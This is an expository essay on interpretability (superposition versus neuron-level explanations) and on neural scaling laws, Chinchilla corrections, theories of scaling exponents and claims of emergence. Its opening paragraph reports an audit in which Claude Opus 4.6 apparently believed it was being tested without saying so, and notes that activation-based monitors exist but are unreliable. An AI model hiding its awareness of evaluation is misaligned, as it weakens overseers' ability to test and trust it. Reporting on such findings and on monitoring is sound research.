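*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for how closely the result matches the original. The method does not use the toy model's picture of separate features. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. The training does not reward descriptions for being true, so the team checked these cases with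 other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this sort, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

### Back to neurons

Others began to ask whether superposition was the right explanation. The most famous puzzling neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the case for superposition, now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

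A neuron can respond to several things without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had pointed out earlier. A commenter there joked that entropy must be "polysemantic", the field's word for a neuron with several unrelated meanings, because it sometimes goes up when two gases mix, since anyone who had never heard of entropy would see only a strange list of examples.

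*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, reports new experiments. He retrained InceptionV1 with a modernized design but the same size and data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job and about 7% had two related ones, though he acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job.

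Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for a password-cracking program and for a Gospel. In both cases it was adding "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, though it had first looked like a mixture of unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

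*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In the model it tested, keeping fewer than 8% of the neurons in the active parts raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Following a larger model's computation would therefore mean reading more neurons, however clear each one was.

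### What a toy can prove

Cammarata's image networks point to a weakness in the toy model's basic experiments. He trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones represented broader concepts rather than squeezing unrelated ones together. One neuron covered cars in general, where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car. The toy network could not do this in the basic experiments, because Elhage and colleagues made its features independent of each other. No two were related the way a taxi and a van are, so the network could only drop features or make them overlap. When Elhage and colleagues trained the same kind of network on related features, it could merge them. What the network does with too little room therefore depends on how the experimenter builds the data.

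The experiments prove that gradient descent can produce superposition, and they show the conditions under which superposition helps a model. They don't establish whether real networks meet those conditions, and Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that it was very unclear what would generalize.

A good defence of the toy model against its critics is that it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons, because its compressed list, h, has no ReLU of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. This is plausible because Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. If Linsefors is right, Elhage and colleagues identified a real effect,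 but it is a poor explanation for the puzzling neurons that motivated their work.

Small models can mislead simply because they are small. Simon and colleagues expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept those failures to keep the theory simple for the cases that matter. If they are right, some effects in toy models will not occur in large ones, and researchers can only find out which by testing a large model.

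In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark ran such a test for modular addition, looking for the clock algorithm in three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. The models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several periods, including 10 and 100, with a straight line for overall size. Interventions on the activations supported the idea that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine exactly how the neurons do this, a step Gromov had written out as a formula for his small network.

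## Scaling laws and the decision to build larger models

Many findings about small networks do not carry over to large ones, but trends in their loss do. Researchers can train a series of small language models, plot their loss against their size, and extend the line to predict the loss of a model a hundred times larger, without knowing anything about the features or circuits inside it. Physicists working with OpenAI fitted the best-known of these lines in 2020 and then helped to build a larger model.

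### Three power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion weights. They used datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. A model with loss *L* typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L), which is about 5% for a loss of 3.

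The loss fell as a power of each of three resources, as long as the other two were plentiful.

| Resource | Law | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Computing power, C | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss |

Computing power is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day. The third law also assumes the best choice of model size and batch size.

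The percentages follow from the exponents. Since 10^(−0.076) is 0.84, multiplying the number of weights by ten cuts the loss by 16% at any starting size. The first formula gives a loss of 2.74 for a model with 150 million weights and 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion, so the typical probability of the correct token rises from 6.4% to 10%. Halving the loss by adding weights takes about 9,000 times as many.

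The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which holds for almost any gas whatever its molecules are. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained the laws, as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics, and admitted that without one it was hard to know when to trust them.

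### What came before

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had already found power laws relating error to the amount of training data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they trained models on larger and larger portions of each dataset, using about 50 years of processor time. Most theories, including several from statistical mechanics, predicted an exponent of at least 0.5, which means that ten times the data would cut the error by at least 68%. The measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. At 0.07, ten times the data cuts the error by only 15%. Better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not increase the exponent.

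The two studies disagreed about how fast data must grow relative to model size, which later became important. Hestness and colleagues found that data has to grow faster than the model, while Kaplan and colleagues found that it can grow more slowly.

Kaplan's team also built on *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which Sam McCandlish wrote with Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI. A developer can speed up training by spreading each batch of examples over more chips, but only up to a point. The slopes from a small batch are noisy, and averaging over more examples removes some of the noise. Once the noise is small compared with the slope itself, further averaging is mostly wasted. If training to a given loss takes *S* steps and *E* examples, the two are related by

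(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and E_min are the fewest steps and examples that could ever suffice. Their ratio, E_min/S_min, is the critical batch size. Suppose S_min is 1,000 and E_min is a million, so the critical batch size is 1,000. Training with batches of that size takes 2,000 steps and 2 million examples, twice the minimum of each. Batches ten times larger reduce the steps to 1,100 but use 11 million examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that in language models, the critical batch size depends on the loss and not directly on the model's size. It doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%.

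This lets a developer estimate fairly precisely how many chips can usefully share a training run. It is also a good example of a physicist's method, since it involves comparing a signal with its noise and leaving out everything else about the network.

### Where the extra computing power should go

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to process the token and four to compute the gradients. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes *C* ≈ 6*ND* operations. With a fixed budget *C*, the developer has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and more training data.

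Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training data as C^0.27. With ten times the budget, a developer should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on about the same amount of data.

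*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights and used three methods to estimate how best to split a computing budget between model size and training data. The best model size grew as the budget raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method. With ten times the budget, a developer should therefore make both the model and the dataset roughly three times larger. To test this, the team used the same computing budget as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-weight model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tasks.

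Their third method fits one formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little data. Replacing *D* with C/6N and setting the slope to zero shows that the best split satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and from this it follows that

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With the constants as other researchers later corrected them, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is small, but by the same formula, a model with well-balanced size and data could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the computing power.

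### Why the first answer was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and much of the improvement comes near the end. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model and took the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

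Experiments show that this explanation, though reasonable, accounts for little of the gap. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
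| Count the cost of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with batch size and optimizer tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

They started from an exponent of 0.84 because Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, which became 0.73 only after a correction for batch size. Kaplan's warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. This was longer than the best total training time for many of the small models. They therefore needed extra data to get past the warm-up, which made the need for data seem to grow slowly as models got larger.

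The output layer gives a score to every possible next token. Kaplan's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so in a two-layer network 128 neurons wide, the output layer has 6.4 million weights and the rest of the network has 0.4 million. Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer's weights out of both model size and training compute. In a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, these weights are about 5% of the total. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated Hoffmann's formula over Kaplan's range of sizes with these weights left out, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with the weights counted and 0.74 without them.

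Pearce and Song attribute most of the error to this omission, while Porian and colleagues found that it accounts for a little over a third. The two groups measure from different starting points, but they agree that the omission matters. Kaplan's team left the weights out because the curves for networks of different depths then fell on a single line. Physicists often choose variables this way, and it is usually good practice, but here it hid an error that was largest in the smallest models.

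Kaplan and colleagues also noticed in the 2020 paper itself that their laws contradicted each other at around a trillion weights. Beyond that size, the law for computing power predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, because the recommended dataset grew so slowly. They suggested that the crossing point might mark the limit of what a model can learn from text. If data instead grows as C^0.5, where C is computing power, the lowest loss the data law allows falls as C^(−0.0475). This is almost as fast as the C^(−0.050) of the law for computing power, so the contradiction nearly disappears.

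### Corrections to the correction

Hoffmann's third fit also had errors. His published formula implied about 70 tokens per weight, although he and his colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published plot and fitted the formula again. They got 20 tokens per weight and an exponent of 0.51 for model size, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. This had also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper made the formula even less accurate.

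Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes reported in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from the sizes a standard formula gives for the same designs. The optimal ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter whichever sizes they used.

The second method, which many laboratories have adopted, also has a flaw. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same computing budget, fit a parabola to their losses and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is not a parabola, so this estimate is off unless α and β are equal. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that the method gives a wrong answer even on perfect artificial data. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that it overstated the best amount of data by about 60% and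 wasted 6.5% of the computing power, or $1.4 million. Most of that waste came from how Meta chose its trial runs, and the parabola problem alone would have wasted very little.

The loss is nearly flat around the best model size, so an error of 60% carries a penalty of only 6.5%. Kaplan and colleagues had noted the same thing, estimating that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more computing power. This flatness makes the best size hard to measure, but missing it slightly takes fairly little extra computing power.

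### Scaling practice in 2026

By 2026, many developers deliberately depart from the best split of compute between model size and training data. According to Czech and colleagues, they usually train small and medium-sized commercial models on far more data than this split would give, but often keep the largest model in a family close to it.

A smaller model trained on more data can cost less overall because it costs less to use after training. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion weights, can reach the same loss if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens (about 100 per weight) instead of 1.4 trillion. Training then costs 30% more, but generating each token costs half as much, so the developer recovers the extra cost after generating about 2.5 trillion tokens.

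Developers now scale up more than pre-training. MIT CSAIL's *A few investigations into the future of LLM scaling*, a talk announcement, describes the future of larger pre-training as uncertain and mentions a proposed alternative, "test-time scaling", in which a model does more computing before it answers. According to Summify's *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan said in a June 2025 talk that two phases of training both scale predictably: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Hoffmann's formula covers only model size and the amount of text, but a developer with more money can now also spend it on more reinforcement learning or more computing per answer.

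### The bet

Kaplan says he found the scaling laws by asking a naive question about how much size and data matter. In a 2025 talk quoted in *lessons from jared kaplan*, a collection of his remarks, he said that physicists learn to look at the big picture and "ask really dumb things". He described what he found as "very, very, very precise and surprising".

Amodei, who guided the 2020 project and had also trained as a physicist, came to the idea through engineering. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he first noticed the pattern at Baidu in 2014, where his speech recognition networks kept improving as he made them larger and trained them longer on more data. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper that Amodei led, which came from that work, as an early example of a power law.

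GPT-3 was the first big test of the scaling curves. It had about 117 times as many weights as the largest model in Kaplan's study. By the 6ND rule, training it took about 3,600 petaflop-days, or ten years on a machine that does 10^15 operations a second. The curves made the result of such an expensive run less of a guess, and Porian and colleagues write that Kaplan's law influenced the choice of GPT-3's size. The GPT-3 paper, whose authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, reported that the loss stayed close to the predicted line over another two orders of magnitude of compute.

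In 2021 all three helped found Anthropic. Its 2023 statement on AI safety gives much the same history, saying that members of the founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the work on GPT-3, partly because of those results. OpenAI kept using the method after they left. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run.

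### Physics, engineering and money

The physicists' contribution was to ask how a few bulk quantities are related, vary them over many orders of magnitude, and look for straight lines on logarithmic plots. They did not derive any of the laws from physics. Simon and colleagues list the use of scaling laws to allocate computing power as a practical benefit of theory, which gives theory somewhat too much credit, because the laws are measurements.

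Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found similar curves without presenting their work as physics, so finding them clearly did not require a physics degree. Kaplan and colleagues covered a wider range, studied the transformer, and gave equations relating model size, data and computing power. A company could use these equations to decide what to buy, which it could not do with Hestness's curves.

Engineers did much of the other work. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) credits four of its ten authors with the fast transformer code and three with the datasets. GPT-3 also needed a company willing to pay for it, and Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the year before. The scaling curves made a large model look like a sound investment. As a rough judgement, physicists supplied the confidence to scale up quickly, in a field where others were already scaling up.

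One criticism is that Amodei knew about the risks, having co-written a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, yet he and his colleagues gave the whole industry a reason to build more powerful systems sooner. Investors want to see a predictable return on spending, and the 2020 paper showed one to every competitor at once.

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic replied to part of this by arguing that the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need to work with such models. It conceded that this is a difficult trade-off, because safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology. But it said that if the most careful researchers hold back too far, they will only ever study systems well behind the best ones.

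The reply is a reasonable defence of training large models when others are doing it anyway, since Anthropic could not have looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet without training it first. It is a much weaker defence of publishing the laws and building GPT-3 in 2020, when few others were trying to build anything that size. A better defence of those decisions is that Baidu's curves had been public since 2017 and someone else would have acted on them. Someone probably would have, but nobody knows how many years later, and safety researchers could have used those years.

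### Explaining the exponents

Theorists who try to explain scaling laws have to specify which exponent they are explaining. Kaplan's 0.076 and the corrected Hoffmann value of 0.35 both describe how loss depends on model size. Hoffmann's is larger mainly because it describes only the loss above *E*, the unavoidable loss, while Kaplan's describes the whole loss, as if it could fall to zero.

A photograph may have a million pixels, but far fewer properties, such as pose and lighting, might be enough to describe it. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Sharma and Kaplan assume that data lies on a surface with *d* dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixels. A network with *N* weights can divide this surface into about *N* regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network fits a linear approximation in each region, its error is proportional to the width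 squared. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to N^(−4/d).

The predicted exponent is therefore about 4/*d*. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this with random teacher networks, where they could adjust *d*, and also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. For language, the theory's weakness is that *d* is hard to determine. Kaplan's exponent implies 53 dimensions, while the corrected Hoffmann exponent implies about 11 for much the same kind of text. In a follow-up, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Yasaman Bahri, Kaplan, Sharma and others distinguished this case from a simpler one, in which the dataset is fixed and the network is already very wide. The remaining loss due to the network's finite width then shrinks as 1/width, whatever the data looks like.

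**Discrete skills.** Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) sets out their three assumptions: the skills are discrete, a network learns the most useful ones first, and how often a skill is needed falls as a power of its rank. If the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a network that has learned the first *n* skills still incurs loss on all the others, and adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^(−α). If each skill also takes a fixed number of weights, loss follows the same power law in model size.

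The skills model also predicts the exponent for data. A network can learn a skill only if the skill appears often enough in the data, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The predicted data exponent is always smaller than the one for model size, but the measured one is slightly larger in the fits by Kaplan and by Besiroglu. With Besiroglu's α of 0.35, the model predicts 0.26 for data, but the measured value is 0.37. This is a serious mismatch, although a real network might not use a fixed number of weights per skill.

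Michaud and colleagues confirmed the basic prediction on toy datasets. They then grouped a language model's predictions into skills by comparing the gradients each prediction produced. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with the right exponent, a result they call tentative. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines both theories using percolation theory, the physics of how random links join points into clusters. With few links, the data forms many separate clusters, which act like skills. With enough links, one giant cluster appears, and the network has to approximate it as a surface. In Brill's version, networks learn many skills gradually and at the same time, rather than one after another.

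Both of these theories make the exponent depend on the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, co-written by Ziming Liu, who had earlier co-written the skills paper, gives a reason the exponent might not depend on the data. When features overlap in a space with *m* dimensions, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/m. Their interference therefore produces a loss proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss.

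*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that this held in the toy network for many different feature frequencies. When the team forced the network to drop features instead of overlapping them, the loss followed the rule of the skills model. They also fitted the losses of four families of public language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. Hoffmann's models gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are slightly below the predicted 1.

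This is a good match for such a simple theory. But the toy network has no layers for processing text, and the team did not study scaling with data. They also needed a measured relation between width and total size to translate Hoffmann's exponent. They expect depth to matter more than width in models with over 70 billion weights, which receive most of the spending.

**The statistics of text.** Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponent for data before looking at the learning curve. Their idea is that more data lets a model use words from further back. Two tokens that are *n* places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as n^(−β). In a dataset with *P* tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P. The model can therefore learn to look back about P^(1/(2β)) tokens.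 Each increase in this distance makes the next token more predictable, and the uncertainty that remains to be removed falls as n^(−γ). Putting the two together gives

L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should let the model use context 3.7 times as long and cut the avoidable loss by 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The learning curves of small GPT-2-style models agreed with both predictions within the uncertainties, except for a few points on TinyStories. The separate curves for different distances also coincided when rescaled as the theory prescribes.

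This is the strongest of the four tests, because the formula has no adjustable constants. One step is slightly circular, because nobody can count every possible long passage and the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, though several different kinds of model gave similar values. The experiments also looked at contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models use contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions, so the formula might stop working well before that scale.

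In a 2026 study that Cagnetta and colleagues cite, Maissam Barkeshli, Andrey Gromov and a colleague found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks on graphs, where the data contains no obvious power law. If that is right, the loss can follow a power law even if language does not, and a theory that starts from a power law in language may predict the right number but identify the wrong cause. The superposition theory concerns scaling with network width, and Cagnetta's formula concerns scaling with data, so both could be correct. Neither explains the scaling law for computing power that led people to build GPT-3.

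### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

A developer can't tell from a model's predicted loss what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all tokens and an important skill may affect very few of them. If a model learns a skill that lowers its loss from 5 to 1 on one token in 10,000, its average loss falls by only 0.0004. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss differs by about 0.02 between two runs of the same model with different random starting points, so the loss curve wouldn't show the new skill.

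Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9, it completes a 50-token answer correctly about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it succeeds 61% of the time. Someone who measures only finished answers will see an ability appear suddenly, although the accuracy per token improved steadily.

The loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. The superposition paper suggests that two models with the same loss might differ in how well they reason or respond to such training.

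In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues warned that what models can do could change greatly even as their loss improved smoothly, borrowing the phrase "more is different", which the physicist Philip Anderson had made famous. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth for decades without indicating which technologies people will invent. OpenAI could later predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* claims reliable predictions for only "some aspects" of the model's performance.

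## Whether emergence, phase transition and universality mean what they mean in physics

Kaplan and colleagues took the phrase "more is different" from the title of Philip Anderson's 1972 essay. AI researchers now use the essay's idea of emergence for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and they have also borrowed "phase transition" and "universality". Physicists use all three terms more strictly, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to forecast a large model's behavior by testing small ones.

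### More is different

Anderson's essay is about how systems are described. The laws that govern a magnet's atoms treat up and down alike, yet a cold magnet points one way, and physicists need a new variable, the magnetization, to describe it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, similarly call a property emergent if a few large-scale variables predict the system's behaviour without the underlying details, as density and pressure do for a flowing liquid. This definition doesn't require the change to be sudden.

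In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues cited Anderson but defined emergence without any such variables. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

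Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a phase transition, and *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, credits them with making the term rigorous for language models. That credit is generous, because their definition depends on what forecasters failed to predict, and the threshold changes with the training recipe. Google's PaLM, with 62 billion weights, did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, was close to chance.

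### A jump made by the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the average score is p^20. A more lenient rule counts the wrong tokens, which average 20(1 − p).

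| Chance of getting each token right | Perfect answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.85 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |

The model improves by the same amount at every step on the lenient measure, but on the strict one it goes from almost never right to right a third of the time. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On a test of 50 questions, a model that scores 0.80 on the lenient measure has a 56% chance of getting every question wrong on the strict one, which would make it look completely incapable.

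Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Counting wrong tokens removed the jump, and with more test questions even the smallest models scored above chance on the strict measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. The team also deliberately produced jumps in image networks by scoring them with a cutoff.

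This shows that scoring can create a jump, and it probably created many of the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it created all of them.

### Thresholds and random seeds

Some jumps remain under smoother measures, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes their suddenness as contested. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss. On MMLU, on a similar exam in Chinese, and on mathematics problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. On the two exams, this threshold remained when the team measured the probability of the correct option instead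 of counting right answers. The Brier score, another smooth measure, began to improve earlier, though the team argues that this doesn't always reflect real progress on the task.

The bend resembles the corner in the magnet's curve, but the magnet's corner gets sharper as the magnet gets bigger. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes had the same scores at the same loss, so the bend was no sharper in the bigger models. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their mixture of text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

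Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that researchers see jumps partly because they usually train only one model of each size. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Among models of the same size, they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

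No model with fewer than three layers was highly successful. From three layers on, the share of successful models grew gradually with size. A series with one model of each size can therefore show a jump when one model falls in the low-accuracy group and the next in the high-accuracy group, even though the probability of success has barely changed. The two groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a smooth measure of error, so the choice of metric doesn't explain them.

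A language model behaved the same way. The team reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it 80 times on text that included 10% exam questions. Some copies relearned the multiple-choice format and others didn't. Copies of a model three times the size relearned it consistently.

Krakauer and colleagues think this dispute is about the wrong evidence. They argue that even a real jump in test scores doesn't establish emergence, because a computer program also starts working suddenly when someone adds the last missing part. They want evidence from inside the network, namely a simpler description that predicts what it does. One of their candidates is a transformer that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello and seemed to form an internal picture of the board, though a later study concluded that the picture was a large "bag of heuristics". By their standard, the clock-arithmetic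 network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed is a better example of emergence than GPT-3's arithmetic, because five frequencies describe what its weights compute, even though that computation developed gradually.

### Tests for a phase transition

A claim of a phase transition is easier to test. There should be an order parameter, and the change should get sharper as the system grows. If the change is continuous, like the magnet's, it should also have measurable exponents.

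Some networks have transitions that sharpen with size, as phase transitions in physics do. One example is the limit on how many random answers a single neuron can memorize. With 100 weights, the chance of success falls from 93% to 9% as the number of answers increases over a range equal to 20% of the limit. With 1,000 weights, the same fall happens over a range equal to only 6% of the limit. Ten times the weights makes the relative range about 3.2 times narrower, which is the square root of ten, so the exponent is ½.

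Physicists use such exponents to combine measurements from systems of different sizes. If *m* is the order parameter, *N* the size, and γ the quantity that the experimenter varies, with a critical value γ_c, then near the transition

m ≈ N^(−β/ν) F((γ − γ_c) N^(1/ν))

where F is the same function for every size. With the right β and ν, the curves for all sizes fall onto one. For the neuron, β is 0 and ν is 2. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) proposes this relation for language models, as a hypothesis, and studies models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion weights. But the models come from several developers, so they differ in much more than size.

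Most graphs of emergent abilities can't provide this test, because their horizontal axis is size itself. A physicist changes a magnet's temperature and then repeats the experiment with a bigger magnet. To do the same with language models, researchers would have to vary something else, such as the amount of data, at each of several sizes. Krakauer and colleagues add that "scale" isn't a single quantity like temperature, since it combines a huge number of interacting weights with a huge amount of text. Some claims rest on even less evidence. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds that models with 70 billion weights represent legal reasoning in far fewer dimensions than models with 8 billion, and likens this to symmetry breaking, but comparing two sizes can't show whether the change is sudden.

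A model can also go through a real transition without gaining any ability. Huang and Deng describe one at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. In linear regression with random inputs, noise in the *n* training answers adds an error on new data of

σ²p/(n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and *p* the number of parameters. With 101 examples, the added error is σ² at 50 parameters, 9σ² at 90 and 99σ² at 99. Well past the threshold it comes down again, a pattern that researchers call double descent. Some have offered double descent in neural networks as an example of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues reply that it can't be evidence of emergence if linear regression does it too.

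### Induction heads and grokking

Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase, are the best-known case in language models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that transformers with more than one layer form them early in training, within a fairly short window. During that window, the loss curve has a small bump and the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The difference between the loss on a late token and on an early one is therefore a reasonable order parameter.

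The window ran from about 2.5 billion to 5 billion training tokens, which is short compared with a whole training run. Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar stage in their small transformer, but neither team established that the window narrows as models grow. The heads are a good case of emergence because they are a real mechanism, but nobody has shown that they form in a phase transition.

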